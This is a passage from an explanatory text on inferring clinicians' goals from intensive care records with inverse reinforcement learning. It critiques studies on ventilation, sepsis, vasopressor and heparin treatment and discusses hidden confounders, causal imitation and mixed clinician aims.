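Apprenticeship learning, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced in 2004, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as "the pressure is low this hour" and "the clinician gives the drug". It compares policies by their **feature expectations**, the discounted total of each feature over a stay. In the running example, a patient who starts with low pressure accumulates 2.54 hours of low pressure and 2.78 doses under the recorded clinicians, compared with 4.13 hours and no doses under a clinician who never treats.

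If the recorded policy is the better of the two, avoiding 1.59 hours of low pressure must be worth at least 2.78 doses, so an hour of low pressure must be at least 1.75 times as bad as a dose. Each rival policy gives another such inequality. The method finds the weights that satisfy the inequalities by the widest margin, then finds the best policy under those weights and adds it to the rivals. It repeats these steps until a new policy has nearly the same totals as the recorded policy.

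This can fail even in the small example. A clinician who treats every hour of low pressure and never treats normal pressure would see 2.32 hours of low pressure and give 2.32 doses. Both totals are lower than those of the recorded clinicians, so no pair of penalties makes the recorded policy the best. The softmax model can still fit the same record because it gives the worse choice some probability.

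Yu and colleagues tried apprenticeship learning first, but the learned policy did not converge. They attributed this to features that depend on length of stay and on how often staff insert or remove the breathing tube. Both vary with the patient's circumstances, shortages of intensive care beds and each clinician's preferred strategy, so the feature totals did not separate expert treatment from other treatment. A patient who leaves early to free a bed has fewer recorded hours, and the method can only count that difference as evidence of the clinicians' treatment goals.

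They then switched to Bayesian IRL, which scores each recorded action separately and so doesn't need stays of similar length. This solved the convergence problem but didn't account for bed shortages. If a clinician removes a tube early because another patient needs the bed, Bayesian IRL still counts the removal as evidence of what the clinician wanted for the first patient.

### Seven weights for ventilation and sedation

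Yu and colleagues gave their model eight possible actions, each combining ventilator on or off with one of four propofol levels. They required the seven reward weights to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The table shows what each weight multiplies and its fitted value. Equal weights would be about 0.14 each.

| Weight | What it multiplies | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Breathing rate, heart rate and arterial pH staying within range | 0.26 |
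| C2 | Penalty for sudden changes of more than 20% in these | 0.06 |
| C3 | Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| C4 | Each further step off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| C5 | Penalty for being off it when oxygen levels or settings are outside the limits | 0.08 |
| C6 | Each further step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| C7 | Penalty for going back on | 0.02 |

Testing a set of weights requires working out how someone with those weights would treat patients. Yu and colleagues did this with **fitted Q-iteration**, which needs only recorded steps. It first sets the value of each state and action to the immediate reward. It then recalculates the value for every recorded step as the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next recorded state, fits a regression to these values (here an ensemble of small decision trees), and repeats. Their estimates settled after about 40 rounds.

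The weak point is the reliance on the "best action", because the action with the highest estimated value may be one that clinicians hardly ever took in that state, which makes its value an extrapolation. Taking the maximum tends to select extrapolations that are too high, and the next round passes the error back to earlier states. One could correct the estimate by trying the action at a bedside or in a faithful simulator, but not from the records alone.

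Bayesian IRL searches for reward weights by repeating this calculation. At each step it proposes a small change to the weights, runs fitted Q-iteration again, and calculates how probable the recorded actions are under the exponential choice model. It is more likely to keep changes that make the recorded actions more probable. In principle, the search produces a distribution of plausible weights, which would show how firmly the records determine each one, but Yu and colleagues report a single set.

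They compared it with equal weights and three sets of random weights on 141 held-out admissions. The last three columns of the table give the share of recorded actions that each policy reproduced.

| Weights | C4 (off) | C6 (on) | Ventilator | Propofol | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 0.12 | 0.28 | 99.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Equal | 0.14 | 0.14 | 99.6% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Random 1 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 45.7% | 51.0% | 23.5% |
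| Random 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 35.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Random 3 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 34.9% | 54.1% | 17.2% |

The fitted weights beat equal weights by 0.4 percentage points, or about 600 of the 150,100 test steps. The average test admission contributes more than 1,000 steps, so a single patient could account for the difference. Yu and colleagues were surprised that such different weights performed so similarly, but still concluded that doctors prioritize physiological stability and the cost of time on the ventilator over the other terms. The records don't support this ranking, because equal weights on all seven terms fit them almost as well.

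The poor results of the random sets show that the weights matter, mostly for the ventilator. C6 is at least as large as C4 in the two sets that succeed and smaller in the three that fail. C4 rewards the policy for each step off the ventilator. Yu and colleagues call C6 a penalty for staying on, but their printed formula adds it, which makes it a reward. If they ran the formula as printed, the successful sets are the ones that reward being on the ventilator at least as much as being off it. Five sets are too few to establish this, but it would reverse the meaning of the largest weight. The clinicians would seem to value time on the ventilator, as one would expect with ten-minute steps, because almost every recorded choice is to leave the machine as it is. A rule that never changed the ventilator's status would also agree with the clinicians more than 99% of the time in a typical stay.

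Even a well-determined weight would not show how much clinicians care about a term, because the terms have different scales. C1 applies at every step, while C3 applies only when the patient comes off the ventilator. Within C1, the printed formula changes by about 1 when the heart rate goes from 100 to 150, but by only about 0.002 when arterial pH goes from a normal 7.4 to a dangerous 7.0 (taking 7.3 to 7.5 as the acceptable range). A large weight on C1 is therefore almost no evidence of how much clinicians care about pH. Similarly, the weight of 0.02 on C7 does not mean that clinicians hardly mind having to put a patient back on the ventilator.

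No term in the reward refers to sedation. Propofol affects the reward only through its effects on vital signs and on coming off the ventilator, so the fit provides no information about comfort or agitation. This may be why propofol agreement barely changes with the weights: one random set came within 0.1 points of the fitted set.

Yu and colleagues also argue that clinicians attend more to physiological stability than to oxygenation, because the fitted policy's decision trees relied most on age, heart rate and breathing rate. But the equal-weights policy relied on the same three. Age isn't in the reward, and it ranks first because it helps predict how a patient will do, not because it reflects what clinicians want.

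They also split the test patients by how well treatment had gone. The fitted policy matched 44.5% of sedative doses for patients who came off the ventilator at the first attempt and 63.4% for those who had to be intubated more than once. They regard the first group as the expert cases, so the reward is worse at reproducing the treatment they most wanted to explain than the treatment they considered mistaken. They conclude that the method led to better vital signs and fewer reintubations than ordinary reinforcement learning, but their results include no such comparison.

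### Starting from imitation

Other researchers tried to control the extrapolation by keeping the learned policy close to what the clinicians did. Lee and colleagues kept the totals of apprenticeship learning but estimated them with a neural network. If φ(s, a) is the list of features for a state and action, the discounted totals μ(s, a) obey an equation of the same form as the one for Q:

μ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ · (average of μ at the next state, under the policy in question)

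A network can learn μ from recorded steps the same way it would learn Q, and multiplying μ by the weights gives the long-run value. The estimate is reliable only where the policy chooses roughly the same actions as the clinicians. Lee and colleagues therefore first trained a network to predict the clinicians' action and the patient's next state, and used it as the starting policy. Without this starting policy, the method didn't converge on the sepsis data.

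The final policy chose the same vasopressor level as the clinicians 79% of the time. Two earlier methods, starting from the same policy, matched the clinicians 39% and 36% of the time. But the starting policy, which involves no reward, had already reached 80%. Lee and colleagues argue that the achievement is finding a reward that leads to the clinicians' behaviour, instead of copying the behaviour directly.

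How much that explains depends on the features in the reward, which came from the inner layers of the imitation network. The network had learned them partly to predict the clinicians' actions, so a weighted sum of them can come close to rewarding the policy for doing whatever clinicians do. The published plots fit this suspicion. They show a high reward for a large dose when blood pressure is low, heart rate is high or platelets are low, and a low reward for giving nothing. This resembles the odd reward in the running example, under which giving the drug at low pressure is valuable in itself. Clinicians who looked at the patterns found them sensible, but they would say the same of any accurate description of when they give the drug.

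Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez avoided that outcome by making the reward depend only on the patient's condition. They adapted **adversarial IRL**, which trains a classifier to distinguish recorded steps from steps generated by the current policy. Steps that the classifier classifies as recorded earn a high reward. The policy is trained on that reward, and the process repeats until the classifier can no longer distinguish recorded steps from generated ones. The method splits the learned reward into a part that depends on the state and a shaping term that doesn't affect the best policy. To generate steps without treating new patients, they took the next state from a recorded patient in a similar condition who had received the same treatment.

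The starting imitation policy matched 73.7% of clinicians' actions, each of which was one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Adversarial IRL with a flexible reward matched 71.1%. A readable version, which divided each of the five variables into low, medium and high, matched 64.4%. Most of the mismatches were at high doses. The readable reward has 243 combinations of ranges, about 73 of which received an appreciable weight. The best and worst combinations were similar across runs, but the order of those in between varied.

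A practising intensivist who reviewed the result agreed that these treatments aim to raise blood pressure and urine output. The model's boundary for low blood pressure was about 47, lower than he expected, though he thought a clinician might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. He disagreed with some of the intermediate rewards, which penalised creatinine (a marker of kidney function) more than blood pressure, although the treatments have little effect on creatinine. His review is good evidence that the extremes of the reward aren't absurd, but weaker evidence that the method discovered them, since he could have stated the same aims beforehand. A single reviewer also can't show how much clinicians differ.

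### A wrong sign that costs nothing

Chang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the form of the reward can determine which goal clinicians appear to have. They also used adversarial IRL, but based the reward on the state that a model predicts the patient will reach under each treatment. They fitted this reward in two forms. The linear form gives each variable one slope, so more of it is always better or always worse. The additive form gives each variable a curve, which can favour a middle range.

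Policies from the two rewards matched 74.8% and 74.7% of the clinicians' actions, but the rewards often differed on whether higher or lower values of a measurement were better. In the additive reward, mean blood pressure becomes more desirable above 65 and less desirable above 100, and lactate becomes less desirable above 2. Both patterns agree with a reward that clinicians had designed for the same problem. The linear reward favours higher lactate, lower systolic pressure and lower consciousness. Despite its similar match rate, its policy prescribed only fluids and no vasopressors.

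Chang and colleagues say the slopes are reversed because a straight line can't represent a preference for a middle range, so the fit compensates by changing the signs of related variables. The additive form is more believable, but it gives a high reward to low blood oxygen and to a systolic pressure of about 200. They attribute the blood pressure result to the type of model. A researcher who recognises these rewards as artefacts is using medical knowledge to correct the fit, and that knowledge is least available where the inferred goal would be new.

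They also tested the methods in a simulated sepsis problem with a true reward they had specified. In one version, that reward was linear and the discount factor was 0.5. The linear method matched the reward's form and was given an exact model of how patients respond and 5,000 courses of optimal treatment, but it still recovered the wrong slope for glucose. Its policy scored 0.343, compared with 0.345 for the expert. A learned reward can therefore reverse a goal and still lead to nearly optimal treatment in the same setting.

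This study also depended on imitation. During the first half of training, a penalty kept the policy close to one that copied the clinicians. When Chang and colleagues removed the penalty, agreement on the hospital data fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. They acknowledge that the penalty and early stopping can produce good agreement whatever the reward.

Lim and Lee restricted the form of the reward the least. Their neural network assigns a reward to any patient state paired with any of six heparin doses. Training raises the total reward for recorded treatment courses and lowers it for courses that the current policy generates in a fitted patient model. To limit extrapolation, they lowered the estimated values of generated steps and raised those of recorded ones. During training, the policy improved on a separate reward for keeping aPTT between 60 and 100 seconds. This is encouraging because the learned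 reward was fitted without direct access to aPTT, but they seem to have computed the score in the patient model, so it is only as reliable as that model's predictions.

Their policy's score rose from 11.7 with 100 patients to 19.5 with 500, then, oddly, fell to 12.7 with 1,500. Lim and Lee suggest that the quality of treatment varied among the additional patients. If so, the reward depends on which clinicians are in the sample. But they report no measure of spread for the scores, so the pattern could also reflect chance differences between training runs.

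### Narrowing the candidates in other ways

Since several rewards can fit the same records, a researcher can report the whole set instead of picking one. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, in *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, restrict the candidates to rewards whose policies don't perform too differently from past practice and which researchers can evaluate with confidence using the available data. This tests whether a reward is safe to work with more than whether clinicians hold it. Applied to the ventilator records, this approach would produce a range of weights instead of seven numbers.

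Tan and colleagues learned a reward from graded discharge summaries rather than from clinicians' choices. The grades run from 1 to 5 and cover 25,370 sepsis stays, and the reward is trained so that courses with better grades receive a higher total reward. The probability that one course ranks above another rises with the difference between their total rewards, in the same exponential form that the softmax model uses for actions. Because the method doesn't model clinicians' choices, it doesn't need to assume that they chose well. In offline evaluation, the resulting policies were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock than policies trained on outcomes alone, with similar mortality.

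It does rely on the grading scale, which the researchers wrote. Grades 1 and 2 are for patients who died and grades 3 to 5 for those who survived, so the scale ranks every survivor, even one in a near-terminal condition, above every patient who died. The summaries can affect only the order within each group. The treatment data also stop 48 hours after the diagnosis of sepsis, while a summary covers the whole admission. If a patient improves for two days and then dies of a complication in the third week, the fitted reward has to account for the low grade using only those first two days of treatment.

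## When the clinician knew something the record does not show

So far we have assumed that the researcher sees everything the clinician saw. Benac and colleagues give a small example in which this is false. Doctors choose between treatments A and B. A is better for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and B is better for the rest. The doctors check every patient's blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset does not include it.

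A researcher with this dataset sees only that 25% of patients received A and 75% received B. If each patient gets one treatment and nothing later matters, a softmax model with a temperature of 1 gives B a reward that is log(0.75 / 0.25) = log 3, or about 1.1 units, higher than A's. The model fits the percentages exactly, and it implies that B is better for everyone and that the doctors choose badly for one patient in four. More patients would only make the estimate of 1.1 more precise.

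A program that maximises this reward would give everyone B, which is wrong for a quarter of them. A program that copied the doctors' frequencies by giving A to a random quarter would do worse, treating 62.5% of patients correctly (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75).

Unrecorded information can also distort how well a treatment seems to work. In the vasopressor example, suppose that the patient is bleeding internally in a fifth of low-pressure hours, and that the clinicians know when this happens but the dataset doesn't record it. For simplicity, assume that bleeding in one hour doesn't predict bleeding in the next. The clinicians withhold the drug from a bleeding patient because the pressure recovers 30% of the time with or without it. They give it in all other low-pressure hours, and the pressure recovers 70% of the time, compared with 60% if they had withheld it.

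These numbers reproduce the low-pressure rows of the original table exactly. The drug appears to add 40 percentage points to the chance of recovery, but it adds at most 10. Under the softmax model with equal dose penalties, an hour of low pressure seemed 2.8 times as bad as a dose. For clinicians who knew that the drug added only 10 points to think it worth giving, they would have to consider an hour of low pressure at least 7.6 times as bad as a dose.

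### Hidden from the dataset, or hidden from everyone

A **confounder** is a factor that affects both the treatment and the patient's outcome. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate hidden confounders that the expert could see from those that nobody could. In their airline ticket example, staff set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events that the dataset lacks. The final price also depends on operating costs, which staff don't know when they set the margin.

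The clinician could see the bleeding, but nobody could see other confounders, such as an infusion pump that runs slightly fast. If the chart records the volume delivered, the extra drug looks like part of the clinician's decision, and it also changes the patient's blood pressure. The medication documented in the chart may also differ from what the patient received, a problem that *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) addresses. A reward should account for the bleeding, because the clinicians acted on it, but not for the pump's extra dose, which nobody intended.

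A hidden fact does less harm if the clinicians didn't know it either. An undetected infection, for example, makes outcomes harder to predict, but it doesn't bias the comparison between treatments if the recorded state includes everything the clinicians used to choose them.

### How much would have to be missing

Benac and colleagues assume that the clinicians were nearly optimal and ask how much information must then be missing from the record. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, finds the smallest change to each patient's reward that would make that patient's recorded treatments look optimal.

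The method first fits one reward for all patients by ordinary IRL. It has no transition model, so it trains a neural network for Q to make the recorded actions probable while approximately satisfying the Bellman equation on the recorded steps.

It then freezes this shared reward and gives each patient an adjustment. The method places a set of points among the recorded states. At each point, each patient has one number per action, which raises or lowers the reward for that action in similar states. For one patient, the vasopressor might be worth 2 units more than usual when blood pressure is near 60. Training chooses numbers that make the patient's actual treatments probable, with a penalty for large adjustments. Another penalty keeps the Q values for a patient with no adjustment close to those from the first phase, so that better agreement with the actual treatments has to come from the adjustments.

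The size of an adjustment is the sum of its absolute values, counted once per patient however many decisions it affects. The adjustments enter the reward without a learned multiplier, because the method could otherwise make every adjustment tiny by making the multiplier huge, which would make the sizes meaningless. The temperature also affects the scale, so Benac and colleagues keep it fixed when they compare sizes.

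In the two-treatment example, the shared reward is 1.1 units higher for B than for A. The adjustment needed to make each patient's actual treatment 95% likely is about 4.0 units for a patient who received A and 1.8 for one who received B, with an average of 2.4 across patients.

Benac and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data:

- In the navigation tasks, simulated experts cross a square and turn left or right in certain regions according to a fact hidden from the learner, which sees only their position.
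- In a simulator of low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour, the expert decides each month for up to 30 months whether to give chemotherapy.
- The hospital data cover 1,684 stays in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III from the same Boston hospital. All the patients had low blood pressure, and each hour clinicians gave a vasopressor, fluids, both or neither.

The navigation and glioma tests used 500 expert trajectories per environment. The table shows agreement with the expert's actions before and after the adjustments. The navigation figures cover only the regions where the hidden fact matters, because ordinary IRL was already at least 99.6% accurate elsewhere.

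| Task | What the learner saw or lacked | Shared reward only | With adjustments | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | Lacked one yes-or-no fact | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked turns | Lacked one yes-or-no fact | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two separate turns | Lacked two yes-or-no facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Glioma | Saw all but quiescent tissue | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
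| Glioma | Saw month, quiescent and damaged tissue | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Glioma | Saw month only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| MIMIC-IV | Saw time and 14 clinical variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| MIMIC-IV | Saw time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| MIMIC-IV | Saw time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation results are good evidence that the size of the adjustments can track missing information when experts are nearly optimal. The size was about the same whether a single hidden fact governed one turn or two, and it more than doubled when there were two hidden facts. The adjustments also fell into two or four groups, matching the possible combinations of facts. In the glioma simulator, the adjustments were largest at the times when ordinary IRL predicted worst. With only the month visible, these times were around months 3, 9 and 22.

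In the hospital data, adding weakly predictive variables hardly changed the size, but adding all the clinical variables reduced it by 59%. Benac and colleagues suggest that the remaining 5.63 may partly reflect bedside assessments and other context that MIMIC-IV lacks.

### Missing information or error?

That reading assumes the clinicians were nearly optimal. Suppose the doctors in the two-treatment example never checked the pressure and gave A to a random quarter of patients. The dataset would be the same, so the average adjustment would still be 2.4. The size of the adjustment measures how poorly the recorded state and the shared reward predict treatment, whatever the reason.

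The adjustments are also very flexible. With 30 points and four actions, each hospital stay has 120 adjustable numbers, while the average stay has only about 59 hourly decisions. The penalty keeps many of the numbers near zero, but the method fits them to the same decisions it then uses to measure agreement. With no clinical information except the time, agreement reached 90.2%, slightly more than with all 14 variables. The rise from 63.2% to 89.4% is therefore weak evidence that hidden information explains the clinicians' choices. The 63.2% from the shared reward alone is the fairer figure to compare with the 50–60% that earlier methods achieved on this task, though Benac and colleagues use the higher one.

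One useful control would give the learner everything the expert saw, to check that the size falls to nearly zero. Even the fullest glioma test left out the quiescent tissue. A second control would add known errors to the expert's actions, to see how much of the size could come from error alone. Each result comes from a single set of demonstrations, without error bars.

The method doesn't recover the hidden fact or correct the shared reward, which still puts B above A by 1.1. The adjustments change only the reward, so a clinician who withholds the drug because it won't help a bleeding patient appears to dislike giving it to that patient. A different goal or a mistaken belief about the drug could produce the same adjustment. Benac and colleagues recommend treating a large adjustment as a warning to collect better data or interpret later analyses with caution.

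### Treating departures as poor care

*Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) treats large departures from the consensus among clinicians as signs of poor care and removes them before inferring the goals. Minimum-perturbation IRL makes the opposite assumption, though Leo Benac and Finale Doshi-Velez worked on both.

They studied 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, also from MIMIC-IV. They grouped the patients' measurements into 200 states and fitted a reward to all the stays by maximum-entropy IRL. For each decision, they calculated how much less reward they expected in the next state after the action taken than after the best available action. They averaged these shortfalls over each stay, discarded the stays with the largest averages and fitted the reward again. For the main results they kept half of the stays, and keeping 20%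 or 80% gave similar trends.

In the two-treatment example, the first fit would favour B, so every patient who received A would have a shortfall. Discarding the half of patients with the largest shortfalls would remove everyone who received A. The second fit would then use only patients who received B, even though a quarter of all patients needed A.

For low blood pressure, pruning raised the rewards of the states whose recommended treatment changed, relative to the others (p = 0.001). Bovenzi and colleagues think poor decisions had obscured the value of those states. They also found that patients with the worst scores tended to end up in states with lower rewards. But those rewards come from the same kind of model used to score the decisions, and a patient with an unrecorded complication could both need unusual treatment and end up in a worse state.

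Survival data give little support for treating the discarded stays as poor care. Pruning was not significantly associated with death in hospital among patients with low blood pressure (p = 0.29) or sepsis (p = 0.51). Bovenzi and colleagues fairly point out that death is a crude measure and that patients differ at the start, but the claim that these stays reflect poor care still lacks outside support.

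The scoring also penalises some decisions that could be right. It considers only the next state, so it misses benefits that take longer to appear. Its reward also has no term for the treatment, so a clinician who withholds a vasopressor to avoid its side effects can get a poor score even when the record shows everything the clinician knew. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that a bad first model could cause useful stays to be discarded and that clinicians may not clearly agree.

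These problems affect the study's conclusion about inequality. Among patients with low blood pressure, the estimated gain from consensus treatment was larger for Black patients than for White patients, by 0.0098 on a reward scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.026). Bovenzi and colleagues suggest that Black patients received worse care. (They report the uneven gains for sepsis in their introduction but for low blood pressure in their results.) Unequal care could produce this pattern, but so could differences in illness that clinicians noticed and the dataset did not record. Someone who used the reward model to choose between these explanations could mistake appropriate treatment for discrimination or excuse real discrimination.

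### What could settle the question

Recorded states and treatments alone are not enough to determine whether clinicians chose inconsistently or responded to something the record omits. Suppose clinicians give a drug in 80% of the hours that look alike in the record. They may be choosing inconsistently, or giving the drug exactly when they see an unrecorded sign that is present in 80% of those hours. The same argument applies to any recorded frequencies.

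Reviewing full charts could provide some of the missing evidence. For a sample of unusual decisions, one group of clinicians would see only the recorded variables, and another would also see the notes and images available at the time. Neither group would see the actual treatment or outcome. If only the second group tended to choose the actual treatment, the unusual decisions probably reflected information missing from the recorded variables. If both groups rejected it, error would be more likely, though the notes might also lack something the treating clinician saw.

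Staff schedules could also help, because clinicians assigned by rota rather than by the patient's condition should see similar mixes of patients. If some still give the drug far more often, hidden differences between patients can't easily explain it. Comparing outcomes across shifts would then help show which practice is better, provided the clinicians didn't also differ in other care. A randomised trial in patients whose treatment clinicians disagree about would give stronger evidence about the treatment, although an average result could still hide a subgroup that the clinicians had correctly recognised.

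### When copying works without the hidden information

A program may be able to match the clinicians' results even if nobody can recover what they knew. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, work out when this is possible for a single decision. Their first example uses drone footage of a highway, where drivers respond to the tail lights of the car in front but the footage doesn't show the lights. In their numerical version, the drivers always get a reward of 1, while a program that perfectly copies how often they accelerate in each recorded situation gets 0.5.

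To apply Zhang and colleagues' **π-backdoor criterion**, a researcher draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, including causes that the dataset lacks, and then erases the arrows that leave the treatment. Any remaining link between treatment and outcome comes from something other than the treatment's effect. Copying works if some set of variables that the program can see before it acts blocks every remaining link.

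If such a set exists, the program should copy how often clinicians chose each treatment for each combination of those variables' values. Its outcomes will then have the same distribution as the clinicians', even if nobody knows the reward. Otherwise, no policy derived from the records is guaranteed to match the clinicians in every situation the diagram allows.

Suppose clinicians sometimes give less vasopressor because the pharmacy is slow, and the delay affects the patient only through the dose. The dataset doesn't need to record the delay, because the delay creates no other link between treatment and outcome. The bleeding does create one, and no variable in the two-state record blocks it. Much of what clinicians notice at the bedside concerns how ill the patient is, which affects both treatment and outcome, so the condition that recorded variables block every such link will probably often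 fail in intensive care. The records can't generally show whether an unblocked link exists, so people who know the ward have to judge that.

Adding recorded variables can also make imitation worse. Suppose nurses check patients more often when the ward is well staffed and when they suspect that a patient is deteriorating. Clinicians are also more willing to start the drug when the ward is well staffed, but they don't know about the nurses' suspicions. A program that uses the number of checks to choose treatment would give the drug more often to deteriorating patients, which the clinicians did not do. Its outcomes could differ from theirs even if it perfectly copied how often they gave the drug at each number of checks.

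Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this problem in a modified driving task. Their program used only the speed of the car in front and almost exactly matched the drivers' distribution of rewards, with a total difference of 0.0018. A program that also used the braking of a car to the left matched it less closely, with a difference of 0.2937.

When the condition fails, a program can sometimes aim instead to reproduce the distribution of a measurement in the records. This requires that the treatment and the hidden factor affect the final outcome only through that measurement, and that the researcher can work out how different policies would change its distribution. Blood pressure would qualify only if the drug and the hidden condition affected survival solely through blood pressure, which is unlikely for a drug with harmful side effects.

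### Long stays and clues from the past

For treatment over many hours, the program needs a suitable set of variables for every decision, and its own later decisions will replace the clinicians'. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) shows that choosing the right variables isn't enough. The paper reports simulations of robots moving through mazes with a hidden wind and a misleading compass. A program that copied the expert's actions using the right variables achieved 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, where successful runs took about 300 steps. That figure fell to 71.2% in a larger maze of about 700 steps and to 30.8% in a task of more than 1,000, because small errors took the robot into situations that the expert had never demonstrated.

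Stays recorded in ten-minute steps can be just as long. Tagor and colleagues' new methods averaged about 90% of the expert's success, but they learned partly by trying actions in the simulator, which a hospital can't allow with patients. They also use only a fixed window of recent history, which assumes that earlier events no longer matter.

The history of a stay can contain clues to what the clinician knew. If bleeding lasted for several hours, a clinician who had withheld the drug during the past three hours of low blood pressure would probably withhold it again. Shao and colleagues use this idea to estimate what the clinician would do on average, given the history.

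The difficulty is that disturbances nobody saw also leave traces in the history. Shao and colleagues assume that the recorded action is the expert's intended action plus a random disturbance, and that disturbances far enough apart in time are independent. Suppose a pump error lasts less than six hours. History from at least six hours ago can't predict the present error, but it can still help predict the patient's present condition. The method therefore looks for a policy whose predictions are right on average for each possible older history:

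E[recorded action − policy's action | older history] = 0

The older history is an **instrument**, a variable that predicts the patient's recent course but is unrelated to the present disturbance. The method first learns to generate recent histories and actions from older ones, then fits the policy to the generated data. It outperformed earlier causal imitation methods in a ticket-pricing simulation and simulated robot tasks.

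Adding a disturbance to the intended action makes sense for an infusion rate, but less sense for a choice between watching and giving the drug. The independence assumption would fail if the same pump ran fast for the whole stay. Longer-lasting disturbances also require older histories, which predict the present less well. The method still can't identify what the expert saw. If the history contains no clue to the bleeding, it can at best average over bleeding and non-bleeding patients.

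### Improving on clinicians without seeing what they saw

IRL can sometimes do better than copying the expert if researchers know something about the form of the reward. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) give a graphical condition for when this is possible despite hidden confounders, a problem Kangrui Ruan and colleagues studied in 2023. The goal is a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert.

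Suppose we know that clinicians dislike both low pressure and giving doses, but not how much they dislike either. Any policy that reduces both is then an improvement, however clinicians weigh one against the other. In the original example, treating every hour of low pressure and no hour of normal pressure appeared to be such a policy, because it reduced both totals.

If clinicians were withholding the drug from bleeding patients, treating those patients too would bring no benefit. Assuming the drug has no effect at normal pressure, the number of low-pressure hours would stay the same instead of falling as expected. Doses would still fall, because patients with normal pressure would no longer receive the drug. To improve on the clinicians, a researcher must therefore know which outcomes are good and be able to calculate what a new policy would do despite the hidden information.

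Recorded traces of the hidden factor may help with that calculation. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses such traces to correct a transition model in an invented nine-hour intensive care task, where treatment depends partly on unrecorded clinical judgement. The corrected model made consistently smaller errors in all but the earliest hours. The simulation specified the reward in advance, so it tested how well the method predicts patients' responses, not whether it recovers clinicians' goals.

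Finding a policy that matches or beats the clinicians doesn't identify their reward either. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that if the details of the reward are unknown, we can't determine the expected reward of any policy from the causal diagram. In the example above, a policy that led to fewer hours of low pressure with fewer doses would be an improvement whether clinicians considered an hour of low pressure twice or ten times as bad as a dose.

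## Separating goals from beliefs, constraints and differences between clinicians

Even if a record includes every fact the clinician knew about the patient, we can still infer the wrong goals from it. The clinician may have pursued an **unobserved goal**, one that shaped treatment but is missing from both the record and the candidate reward. A shortage or a rule may also have removed some treatment options. In either case, IRL explains the clinician's choices using only the terms in the candidate reward.

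### Aims and limits that rewards leave out

Most of the rewards described so far use vital signs, laboratory values and doses. They have no term for a dying patient's comfort or for a patient's refusal of treatment, though both are common reasons to limit treatment. In the Ethicus study of European intensive care units, which Charles Sprung and colleagues published in 2003, doctors limited life-sustaining treatment for 3,086 of 31,417 patients, or about one in ten.

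Bed shortages change treatment too. In 2012, Henry Stelfox and colleagues reported on 3,494 hospital patients in Calgary whose condition suddenly worsened. When no intensive care bed was free, doctors were 33% less likely to admit the patient within two hours than when more than two were free, although this estimate was imprecise. They were also 90% more likely to change the patient's goals of care. A shortage can therefore affect the goals doctors record as well as what they can do.

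Fear of liability has a smaller measured effect. Active-duty patients in US military hospitals cannot sue for negligent care. In a 2019 study, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this rule to estimate that immunity from lawsuits lowers inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. They call the evidence suggestive. Protocols and costs can also lead a clinician to choose a treatment they would not otherwise prefer for that patient.

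A limit on the options can look like a weak preference. Suppose the clinicians in the running example want to give the drug in 95% of low-pressure hours, but no infusion pump is free in 16% of those hours. They would give it about 80% of the time, as in the record. A softmax fit puts the drug's long-run advantage over watching at 1.39 units, but the clinicians' preference when a pump is free is 2.94 units. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that a wrong assumption about the available options can be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

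Hospitals record some of these limits. If the data include do-not-resuscitate orders or the number of occupied beds, a researcher can add them to the state or remove the unavailable actions. Limits that nobody recorded are harder to account for.

### Two aims averaged into one

Suppose clinicians treat half the patients for cure and half for comfort, and the record doesn't show which is which. At low pressure, they give the drug to the cure group 95% of the time and to the comfort group 40% of the time. At normal pressure, they give it to each group 10% of the time. Both groups have the same number of low-pressure hours and respond to the drug in the same way. The last row of the table assumes, as before, that a dose carries the same penalty at either pressure.

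| | Cure | Comfort | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use at low pressure | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Long-run advantage of the drug (log-odds) | 2.94 | −0.41 | 0.73 |
| Penalty for an hour of low pressure, in doses | 4.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The pooled reward implies a mild preference for the drug, which describes neither group. As with treatments A and B in the previous section, the reward fits perfectly, but a program that maximised it would treat everyone alike. It would give comfort patients the drug in every low-pressure hour, though clinicians withheld it from them 60% of the time.

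More patients wouldn't help if each contributed only one decision. Repeated decisions can reveal the groups, because a patient who has gone without the drug is likely to go without it again. With two low-pressure hours per patient, clinicians would give the drug in both hours to 53.1% of patients, versus 45.6% if every patient had the same 67.5% chance. We could infer from this difference that patients vary, but not how, because a mixture in which 60% of patients get the drug 90% of the time and the rest get it 34% of the time would produce the same two-hour records.

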